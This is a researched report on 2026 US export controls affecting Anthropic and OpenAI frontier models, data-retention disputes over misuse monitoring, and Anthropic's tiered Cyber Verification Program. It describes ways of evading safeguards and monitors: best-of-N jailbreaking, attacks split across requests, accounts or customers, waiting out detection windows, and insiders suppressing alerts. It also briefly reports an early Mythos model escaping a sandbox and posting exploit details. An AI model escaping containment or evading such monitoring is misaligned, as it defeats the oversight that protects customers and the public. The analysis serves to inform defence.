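Two weeks after the directive, on Friday 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and limited it to a small group of customers at the government's request. Hours later, Anthropic said the government had allowed it to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

Lutnick's new letter to Anthropic removed the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic now only had to check whether a request came from a listed organisation, which avoided the problem that had forced the worldwide withdrawal. According to Reddie, the list included major American firms and government agencies.

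Fable 5 stayed offline for a few more days, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. This fits the government's stated worry, because a jailbreak matters most when unvetted people can use it. The users of Mythos 5 were vetted organisations that already had permission to do the work Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block.

OpenAI's case was different because no directive applied to it. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and officials asked it to begin with a limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken with Lutnick two days earlier. OpenAI could legally have refused, but that would have looked risky if, as Sacks claims, Anthropic had refused a request about Fable 5 earlier that month and lost the right to serve it to foreigners.

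Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government individually approved roughly 20 partners, and called this the first launch of a leading American model under a government-managed access list. ABC News said the administration had approved the customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. OpenAI selected and invited the organisations, so the government seems to have cleared a list that the company drew up, but it is not known whether officials removed anyone.

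Only organisations with an OpenAI account representative could take part, and they could not apply or join a waiting list, according to OpenAI's help page *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. Approved customers could use the models through the API, the coding agent Codex or both, depending on their approval, but not in ChatGPT. Security teams that had passed the checks for Trusted Access for Cyber did not qualify automatically, nor did organisations that had tested an earlier version. The government's process therefore bypassed Trusted Access for Cyber, the verification scheme that OpenAI had spent months building for this kind of risk.

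The preview also restricted Terra and Luna, two cheaper and less dangerous models that came with Sol. OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5's, and the public could already use GPT-5.5. Terra might have had particular cyber skills that worried officials, but nothing OpenAI published suggests that it was much riskier than models already on sale.

OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote that government approval of customers should not become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the preview as a temporary step and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. When OpenAI complied, the framework that Trump had ordered was still unfinished, and the agencies had five weeks left to complete it.

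OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution. It judged that Sol did not reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity because, in tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some components of an exploit but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged, however, that tests could not cover every way of combining the model with other tools, and it cited this uncertainty as a reason for both stronger safeguards and a phased release. It is therefore hard to say how much of the delay the government caused. OpenAI might have staged the release anyway, though probably not with such a short list of customers.

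Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that there was no law behind these decisions. She described the process as "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

### How general access returned

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quoted the letter and reported that the withdrawal came 18 days after the directive. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

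By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. But the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. So the dispute's main technical result was to make Fable 5 somewhat less useful for everyday work in order to block a technique that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing new.

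OpenAI began the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, 13 days after the preview started. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration had approved a broad release first. Trump had said in the June order that he was not authorising any mandatory clearance of new models, and OpenAI's participation was legally voluntary, but in practice the company waited for the government's permission.

The government still had influence over Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. When Anthropic announced that the controls had been lifted, it said it was still coordinating with the government to give the model to more Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

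### Effects on customers outside the United States

For the first two weeks, neither American nor foreign customers could use the models, because Anthropic had withdrawn them from everyone. On 26 June, Mythos 5 became available again, but only to a set of US organisations. Foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for access when the export controls ended four days later. By mid-July, Anthropic had begun to supply some organisations abroad, but others, including British banks, still had no date for access.

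A foreign bank or utility that had planned its security work around Mythos 5 therefore lost time compared with American competitors, even if it was in the same programme and had met the same requirements. Fable 5 users abroad lost less, because they could switch to Opus 4.8 or another company's model while they waited, and they got Fable 5 back on the same day as everyone else.

Britain's close security ties with the United States did not protect its access to Fable 5. The directive, as Anthropic described it, covered every foreign national, with no exception for allied governments or their testers. AISI, like the US government, had worked with Anthropic to test the model's safeguards before the launch, but this gave Britain no assurance that it could keep using the model.

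The directive also created work for companies that operate in several countries. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every tool that could call a leading AI model, work out which foreign employees and contractors could reach it, and prepare a substitute. It also warned them to check the substitute against their contracts and data rules before switching. An American company with engineers in India might have to do all of this even if it had no foreign customers. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quoted an expert who expected the move to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region.

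### From approval lists to voluntary commitments

After July, the government relied more on cooperation before a launch than on lists of approved customers. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for official testing.

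These promises overlap with the June order but differ on timing. Anthropic spoke of access before "broad release" and gave no number of days, while the order's 30 days come before release to trusted partners. A company could keep Anthropic's version of the promise while giving a model to the government and selected customers at the same time, but the order's framework would let the government see it first. Anthropic said it wanted binding rules that applied equally to all leading developers. Days before the directive arrived, Amodei had called for a legal power to block dangerous models.

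*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a review by the law firm Spencer Fane, treated the June settlement as unfinished. Lutnick had lifted the requirement for two named models, which left open whether Commerce could impose it on another. By the autumn, companies were again choosing most customers for restricted models themselves, through schemes such as OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

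On 29 September, the White House announced another executive order and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and six AI companies signed the accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the meeting, and described four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits.

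The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In June, by contrast, officials had approved about 20 customers for one launch. Audits and board oversight are mainly ways for a company to check its own conduct, and a company could accept all of them and still choose its customers on its own. The White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

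On 23 July, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a more formal alternative in Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. Obernolte had also signed the letter asking Lutnick to explain the directive. The bill would set federal safety and transparency rules for developers, with stricter rules at each successive tier. One supporter, Representative Scott Peters, presented it as a replacement for a "fifty-state patchwork" of laws (Office of Rep. Obernolte). In early September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

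The bill would also explicitly allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model, after finding in writing that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Trahan (2026)). Lutnick would have struggled to make that finding about Fable 5 on the public evidence, since weaker models could find the same flaws. However, the secretary could also issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination. The government might therefore still suspend or restrict a model at short notice, but it would be using a law written for AI models and would not have to bar people by nationality.

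## The dispute over keeping customers' data for 30 days

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping all prompts to those models, and all their outputs, for 30 days. The rule overrode contracts that promised zero data retention. Anthropic wanted the records to catch attackers who spread their work over many requests. But many of its business customers had obligations to regulators or clients that made it hard to let a supplier hold such records. Within three months, Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced ways to check the records while the customer keeps them.

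### Attacks that no single request reveals

Under zero data retention, classifiers still screened each customer request as it arrived, and the company then discarded the text. This screening works when a single request is plainly harmful.

Aleah Houze, who heads product policy at OpenAI, gave reporters an example of what such screening can miss. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. A student might ask either question, but someone who asks both, days apart and from two accounts, may be planning a break-in. Nobody can connect the two conversations if the first has been deleted.

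Anthropic's help page on the rule, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get past the safeguards. The repetition is obvious in a stored record, but a classifier that checks one version at a time would miss it.

Stolen logins are probably the best argument for keeping records, because each of a thief's requests can look like the customer's own work, and only a change in behaviour over time reveals the theft. Anthropic said it had seen misuse involving credentials stolen from business customers, though it did not say how often. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a related case from the company's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations,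 one AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

The customers who most need privacy, such as banks, hospitals and telecoms companies, are often the highest priorities for admission to defensive programmes. Many of them must follow rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety. If a new supplier stores such data, the customer may have to notify its own clients, amend its contracts and audit the supplier's storage. An honest, well-protected firm can therefore pass every check and still be unable to accept the monitoring.

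### Who could read the records

The rule covered every platform that offered the models, including the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned the next day that there was no opt-out. Customers could still limit the effect by switching on retention for one workspace, a separate area of their account, and keeping zero retention in the others. They could also stay with older Claude models, which kept their existing terms. Individual subscribers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

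The June version of Anthropic's help page, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, set out the limits on staff access. Employees could open a conversation only if the company's systems flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations in a tool that prevented them from copying or exporting the text, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted customers' data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it. Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*.

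Anthropic has since loosened the wording. It now cites a flag as one example of when a reviewer may read a conversation, and it no longer mentions the ban on copying and exporting. In June it told Amazon's customers that retained data would stay in "your AWS environment", but it now says only that the data stays in AWS. The difference matters because a bank controls its own Amazon account but not the rest of Amazon's systems. These edits may be just redrafting, but a cautious lawyer would have to plan for the broader reading.

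The best-known objection came from Microsoft. Warren (2026), in *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns*, reported for The Verge on 10 June that the company was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. Reuters and Windows Central repeated the story and credited The Verge, so all three accounts rest on Warren's unnamed sources. Windows Central used stronger wording, calling the restriction a temporary ban.

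The report is still believable. Microsoft was a Glasswing partner and sold Fable 5 through its own cloud, so it had no general objection to Anthropic. According to Windows Central, it worried that a rival could see flagged material containing customer data or company secrets. The restriction cannot have made much difference at first, because Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone two days later to comply with the government's directive.

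### One stolen key under three systems

Suppose an intruder steals several API keys from a bank. On Monday the intruder asks the model about flaws in the bank's file-transfer software. On Thursday, using a key from another department, they ask for a remote-access tool. The following week they ask which security products would detect the tool, and all three requests pass the classifiers.

Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's automated systems can scan the stored requests together and flag them. An approved Anthropic reviewer then reads the conversations and judges whether they are an attack, and the company can disable the keys. This protects the bank well, but an Anthropic employee may read about weaknesses in its network.

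OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The intruder's prompts and the model's answers go into storage that the bank controls. (OpenAI was also developing a version that would keep them on its own servers, encrypted with keys the bank controls.) An automated system analyzes related requests together and detects the pattern. The bank gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only a category and a severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account.

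If OpenAI does act, the bank can look up the requests in its own records. It may discover the theft, or it may find that its own security testers sent the requests, in which case it can appeal and choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations. The promise that OpenAI's staff will not see content has one exception. The law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images flagged for this and has people review them.

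Anthropic described its own system on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The bank first sets up storage in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit log. The intruder's requests and the model's answers go there, and once the transfer is complete, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials and of attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

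When the systems find the pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which the bank collects from its storage or through an API. Pogorelec reports that the case contains no prompts or responses, and that a security team can feed it into the software that collects its other alarms. No one at Anthropic reads anything; an analyst at the bank looks up the original requests, sees that the keys' owners did not send them, and cancels the keys.

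Both companies promise that their employees cannot read the text, but their software still has to read it. This is less of an intrusion than it may sound, since a hosted model has to process every prompt to answer it. The bigger change is that a record now exists, even for firms that wanted none, because "zero data retention" here means only that the provider keeps nothing. These firms also have to pay their cloud companies for the storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that they must also find staff to deal with the alerts.

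### What the developers can no longer see

A more careful intruder might steal keys from three banks and send one part of the plan through each. If Anthropic held all three banks' records, it could search them for the same phrases or pieces of code. This is much harder when each bank keeps its own records. OpenAI might receive similar signals from three customers in the same week, a useful hint but not proof that one person was responsible. Anthropic's alerts would go to three security teams, none of which would know about the other banks' alerts unless the teams shared them.

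Both companies say they designed their systems with activity across several accounts in mind, but neither said in its announcement whether this includes accounts belonging to different customers. Anthropic also presumably cannot compare traffic on its own platform with traffic to the Claude models that Amazon and Google host, because those two companies run the checks for these models and all the data stays in their systems.

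An intruder could also escape detection by spacing out requests by more than the new system's window. Anthropic has argued that it needs records for "a meaningful period of time", but Help Net Security noted that it never explained why that period should be 30 days or said how long the new system's window is. Anthropic may have a good reason not to publish the window's length, since doing so would show attackers how long to wait, but customers then cannot judge how much protection they are getting.

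Anthropic accepts that a person who reviews a flag can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but says regulated customers want that person to be one of their own staff, who already have the training and permission to see the material. A bank's analyst, unlike Anthropic's reviewer, would also know whether the bank had ordered a penetration test that week. But an analyst who replaces Anthropic's reviewer sees only one company's traffic and may not recognise a new jailbreak that Anthropic has seen elsewhere.

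When Anthropic announced the 30-day rule in June, it said the records would help it defend against new jailbreaks and reduce false positives, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. Under the new system, it does not use customers' records to train its classifiers, so an attack on one bank will do less to improve the safeguards for other customers.

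OpenAI has a different problem. It may have to decide whether to suspend a customer knowing only the type and severity of the activity. Red teams and criminals do similar things, so some of these decisions will be wrong. The customer can correct a mistake by sharing the conversations, but a firm whose legitimate work often sets off alarms may then have to give up some privacy to keep its access.

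The hardest case is a customer who is the attacker. Anthropic's alert would then go to the attackers, who would mainly learn from it that they had been noticed. A rogue employee on the customer's security team could also suppress the alert. OpenAI's design handles these cases better because OpenAI receives its own signal and can act on it without the customer's help. Anthropic's announcement does not mention an equivalent signal to Anthropic.

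Anthropic has other defences. It decides which organisations are eligible, and few attackers could pass for a large bank. It says that its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers it has granted zero retention in the meantime, and that it may withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. These defences work better against crude misuse than against a patient insider at an approved company, which is one of the cases that the 30-day rule covered.

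Neither company said in its announcement how many split attacks its system catches, so the two can be compared only by their designs. If an attacker uses a stolen key, both systems should work about as well as the 30-day rule, and perhaps better, because the customer whose key was stolen has a reason to respond and knows enough to do so. If the customer is dishonest, the 30-day rule gives the developer more data to examine than either system does.

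### How far OpenAI moved Anthropic

In a risk report published the week before OpenAI's preview, Anthropic predicted that the 30-day rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but called it essential for stopping attacks spread over several requests. OpenAI did not adopt the rule, and wrote in its announcement that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let the provider retain sensitive content. It offered its own system as a way to avoid this.

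The next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on X that the company had been working with more than 100 customers on a similar system, and that the two developers had arrived at the same solution. The Stack took this to confirm press reports that Anthropic was about to change its policy. Anthropic officially announced the change on 1 September. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called it a reversal, but the headline overstated the change, because 30-day retention remained the default.

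Douglas's account of the design is credible, because Anthropic could hardly have consulted so many companies in the 13 days between OpenAI's preview and its own announcement. Help Net Security reported that eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, had spent months working out who would hold the data and the keys. The security chief of Wells Fargo said the bank had helped shape the result. These customers' involvement shows that the work began before OpenAI's preview. Their support does not show that the safeguards are good enough, because they were large customers with a strong interest in the outcome.

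OpenAI probably affected the timing. Anthropic's staff first discussed the system publicly a day after OpenAI's preview, although customers would not get it until the autumn. But the press reports alone may have prompted them.

The temporary exemption is better evidence of pressure. In mid-August, Anthropic described retention as essential. On 1 September, it offered eligible customers Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention until the new system was ready. For these customers, it went back to checking requests one at a time, which it had said was not enough to detect the most sophisticated misuse. Anthropic may have considered the risk small because it was choosing the customers and many had strong security teams, but those reasons would have applied equally in June, when it allowed no exemptions.

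Customers' complaints might have produced the same exemption without competition from OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* noted that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of the Americas, said the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on an alternative. The two influences are hard to separate, because a company has more reason to act on a customer's complaint when a competitor offers a comparable model on better terms, as OpenAI promised to do on 19 August.

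Competition had mixed effects on the rules. OpenAI had also checked zero-retention customers' requests one by one, and Private Safety Processing added a check across multiple requests. This brought OpenAI closer to Anthropic's view of how much monitoring is necessary, while Anthropic gave way on who should hold the data. The clear loss of security came in the gap between the exemption and the new system.

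### What applies in December 2026

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The system worked on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with support for Microsoft's cloud to follow. The 30-day rule still applies to everyone without an exemption, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as the models it covers.

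| Customer | What happens to prompts and outputs |
|---|---|
| Individual subscriber | Anthropic stores them, as it did before the rule |
| Business without an exemption | Anthropic or the cloud provider stores them for at least 30 days |
| Business with the temporary exemption | Nobody has to store them, but classifiers still check each request |
| Business using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer stores them in its own cloud account, and automated systems check them |

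The temporary exemption covers only a customer's own internal business applications, and Anthropic calls it a transition to the new system. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts eligible organisations, and others can ask to be considered. Some companies that build products on Claude may extend the exemption to their own business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic. This makes it harder for Anthropic to know who is using the model.

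The exemption also covers only the Fable models. A vetted organisation cannot get zero retention for Mythos 5.2 this way, even if it is a bank that already has zero retention for Fable 5.2. The difference makes sense because Anthropic lifts some of Mythos's safeguards for approved users, so it has more need to record what they do. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. It still offers zero data retention, but for GPT-6 Cyber it generally requires Private Safety Processing as well.

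## What Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program asks of customers

Until October 2026, Anthropic hand-picked most of the organisations that could use its Mythos models for security work. Its separate Cyber Verification Program took applications but covered only Opus and Sonnet models. *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, a help page from that summer, described it as a free programme for professionals whose legitimate work was being interrupted by Claude's cyber safeguards. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos 5.1 and divided the programme into three tiers.

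Most programmers don't need to apply, because anyone can use the public Claude models to review their own code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. But Anthropic said in October that the safeguards on those models block most other security work, so someone who wants to study malware or confirm that an exploit works usually needs approval.

### What each tier allows

Anthropic gives these rules on its current help page:

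| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, responding to incidents, analysing malware, building detection tools, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, imitating real attackers, building attack tools and exploits | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
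| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the security work | The same, plus proof of testing experience or professional standing | The same as Defense Access, plus proof of authority to test such systems and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
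| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand | None |

Every tier includes Mythos 5.2, so a bug hunter with a passport and a paid subscription can now apply to use it. Anthropic gave the Mythos line to about 50 organisations in April. OpenAI is stricter with individuals. Its tier for them, Daybreak Blue, keeps the standard safeguards on the company's newest models.

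In October, the most useful thing the programme offered was probably permission to use Opus 5.5 with fewer safeguards, rather than access to a Mythos model. Anyone could buy Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on. With them off, it scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, according to Anthropic. Mythos 5.2 has since scored 76.3%.

Red Team Access permits much more than the old scheme. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email sent to a customer on 2 September, said that the safeguards would still block command-and-control infrastructure, the servers an attacker uses to direct hacked machines. Red teams often need such servers to imitate a real intruder. Anthropic's current list of forbidden activities does not mention them, although the list may not be complete. The list applies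 to every tier and includes denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system with traffic until it fails), physical damage and election interference.

Specialized Access is for teams that attack systems such as power grids, aircraft operating systems and transfers between banks. Running a power grid does not qualify a company for it, and Anthropic says Defense Access suits most infrastructure operators. But Anthropic moved all of Glasswing's members into Specialized Access, including those that mainly defend their own systems. Anthropic had blocked none of their security work under Glasswing, so a lower tier might have reduced the access they already had.

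Anthropic warns members of every tier that the classifiers may still block work they have permission to do. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), which described "fewer safeguards", was therefore more accurate than LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), which described specialists as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for Claude models without their filters.

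### The security controls and the threats they answer

The controls become stricter with each tier, and Defense Access will have new ones from 15 December.

| Control | Defense Access until 15 December | Defense Access from 15 December | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Any kind | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant |
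| API keys | Replaced at least every seven days | No static or long-lived keys | Replaced at least every seven days | Replaced at least every seven days |
| Company-domain accounts, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Single sign-on, managed devices with malware protection | No | No | No | Yes |

API keys are easy to steal because they are only text. Programmers leave them in shared code and log files, and whoever copies one can use it from anywhere. Replacing keys weekly limits a thief to seven days of access, but an AI agent can do a lot of damage in that time. Anthropic therefore recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which the customer's cloud platform issues a signed statement of a program's identity each time the program needs access. The program exchanges that statement for a temporary credential, so there is no permanent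 secret to steal. An intruder who controls the machine running the program could still send requests from it.

Phishing-resistant MFA protects employees who are tricked into logging in on a fake site. With ordinary MFA, an attacker can take the six-digit code an employee types into the fake page and use it on the real site within seconds. A hardware key instead signs a message tied to the address of the site requesting it, so a signature made for a fake site doesn't work on the real one.

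An attacker who infects an employee's laptop can bypass both kinds of MFA by waiting until the employee has logged in. A company can install updates and security software on a laptop it controls, and can lock or erase it after a theft, but it can do much less about an employee's home computer. Anthropic requires company-controlled devices for Red Team Access but asks for malware protection only in Specialized Access. Omitting malware protection from the Red Team Access requirements is strange, because a red team's laptops may hold working exploits.

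Outbound network controls limit which outside addresses a company's computers can contact. They make it harder for an intruder to send out stolen exploits, and can stop a test from spreading to someone else's network. They also help if the model itself does something it shouldn't. An early version of Mythos Preview broke out of a sandbox and posted details of its exploit online. A firewall that allowed connections only to a short list of addresses could have stopped the posting.

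These measures do little to stop an employee who has permission to use the model and wants to misuse it. Background checks are the only listed control aimed mainly at this threat, and they can reveal only a person's past. Company accounts and single sign-on let the employer cut off someone who leaves. Otherwise, a tester who registered with a private email address might keep using the model after joining another firm.

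The December change will affect small teams most, because large companies may already issue hardware keys and run a system that can authenticate their software. A three-person security team that connects Claude to its tools with API keys will have to rebuild those connections or use Claude only through the app.

### What customers promise and what the software checks

Applicants attest that these controls are in place, but Anthropic's software enforces only some of them. In the Console, the website where API customers manage their accounts, a Defense Access workspace currently accepts only keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December, it will accept no keys. A workspace that breaks the rule stays inactive until an administrator fixes it.

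The rules for the higher tiers are inconsistent. Applicants for Red Team and Specialized Access attest that they replace API keys every seven days, but the Console requires them to turn API keys off. The weekly rule may be for customers who use Claude through a cloud provider, though Anthropic doesn't explain this. A firm that plans its software around weekly keys could pass the review and then find that the software doesn't work.

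The Console also counts users in the two higher tiers. If a company exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it removes someone. The administrator may add only people from the team named in the application, but Anthropic does not say whether the software checks the names.

Anthropic cannot easily verify whether a company ran background checks or restricted its network. It does ask in-house red teams for evidence of a security programme, such as a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. That certificate is stronger evidence than a promise because an outside auditor must assess the company first. But the company can instead submit the cybersecurity section of its annual report, or show that it has paid outsiders for finding bugs for at least a year, and neither proves that its red team's laptops are secure.

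Testing firms have to prove even less about their own security. Anthropic asks them for evidence that they are real and competent, but it relies largely on their own word about their internal security. This is a weakness, because outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems, and a testing firm is a supplier with access to many clients.

Anthropic also monitors members and stores their prompts and outputs by default. A company that is exempt from storage for the Fable or Mythos models can use every model in this programme with zero data retention for internal work. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, only companies with an exemption can join, because Anthropic requires human review of automated warnings for everyone else and Bedrock does not yet support it.

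### How a small testing firm would apply

A firm with six penetration testers and three years in business could qualify for Red Team Access with a single proof of its standing, such as an accreditation from the testing body CREST or a recent entry in the CVE list that credits the firm with finding a flaw. A CVE credit is weaker evidence than it used to be, because AI tools can now find flaws in large numbers.

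This firm has none of these proofs, so it must meet four conditions instead. It needs a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, and at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also provide a recent, redacted contract outline, test report or client reference.

An administrator submits one application for the whole firm from the Console account that the testers will use. Approval doesn't carry over to the firm's other accounts. The certificates should link to the issuer's public directory, because Anthropic says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. The administrator then attests to the six controls for this tier, which include background checks on testers, so the firm has to run those checks before it applies.

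If Anthropic finds that the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it grants that tier while it reviews the rest of the request. The testers could then use Claude to analyse malware but not to build attack tools.

After Anthropic approves Red Team Access, the administrator still has to turn it on:

1. Create a separate workspace, since Anthropic does not allow special access in the default one.
2. Add the testers named in the application. Every administrator of the account also counts towards the limit of 75.
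3. Turn off API keys for the workspace and fix anything else that the Console marks as missing.
4. Open the Programs page, choose Red Team Access and switch it on for that workspace.

A security testing firm with Red Team Access needs a second approval before it can use that access for clients. The first approval covers only "internal use", meaning work on the firm's own code and systems or bug hunting that it does independently. Client work is "external use", and Anthropic removes members who do it without permission. A bank's red team needs only the first approval because it tests the bank's own systems.

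The second application is for a managed service, in which the firm's staff use Claude and the client receives only finished work. The firm must explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. It also names a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility. In an October version of the help page, Anthropic said applicants also had to confirm six security commitments, but did not list them there. The firm can't edit or withdraw the application after submitting it.

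Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. If Anthropic met both targets, the firm could start client work about three weeks after first applying, but Red Team reviews are running late. If the firm later wants to offer code reviews as a separate service, it has to apply again.

Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply for Red Team Access, so a hospital that hires this firm does not need that access itself. The hospital gets a report that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output.

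### Products that show a patch but not the model

Some customers need only the results of Mythos's work. Anthropic argued in August that the riskiest behaviour happens when people use a model directly, because they can try to steer it towards harm. Someone who can receive only a patch or a security alert has much less chance to do this.

An administrator of a Claude Enterprise account can turn on Claude Security, Anthropic's own scanning product, and a user then chooses a body of code to scan. Mythos searches the code in the background and returns a list of flaws, each with a category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. The user can't ask it to write an exploit for any of them. If the user opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to make the repair, it runs only the models the customer already had. A person must approve every patch. The scans first used Mythos 5 and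 now use Mythos 5.2.

Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in writing exploits, which Claude Security does not offer. A company can therefore get much of the defensive benefit while Anthropic withholds that ability.

Still, a list of unpatched flaws can help an attacker. Anthropic says Claude Security scans code the customer owns, but did not explain in its announcement how it checks ownership. Anyone can copy an open-source project into their own account, and if the product then scanned it, they would learn about flaws in software that other people use. They could take that list to another model and ask it for exploits. Output-only access is less dangerous than direct access, but it also needs some vetting.

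Anthropic also lets other companies build such products, and its rules depend on how much control the user gets. In a constrained product, customers cannot direct the underlying Claude model or see its raw output. Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for constrained products in October, but it now accepts them for defensive work if the data is stored. It does not yet accept unconstrained products, such as a security chatbot that lets customers write their own prompts.

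A water company with one security employee may find a product more useful than access to the model. The employee can read an alert from software the company already runs, but may not have time to learn how to direct an AI agent or meet the security rules for using one.

### How biology changes the checks

Biologists apply through a separate scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic announced with Mythos 5.1 at the start of September. Approval for security work does not loosen the biology safeguards. This limits the harm from a stolen account, because the biology classifiers still apply to anyone who takes over a penetration tester's login.

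The programme is for research that Fable's safeguards interrupt. Ordinary users had much the same problem until August, when Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a change had cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Most of its examples were everyday ones, such as interpreting laboratory results or understanding symptoms. Patients and students therefore need special access less, but researchers who work with dangerous biology may still need it.

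Mythos adds only a little for some of this work. Anthropic tests models on designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common step in developing drugs. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, while Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. At least on this test, Opus without safeguards would help a biologist nearly as much as Mythos.

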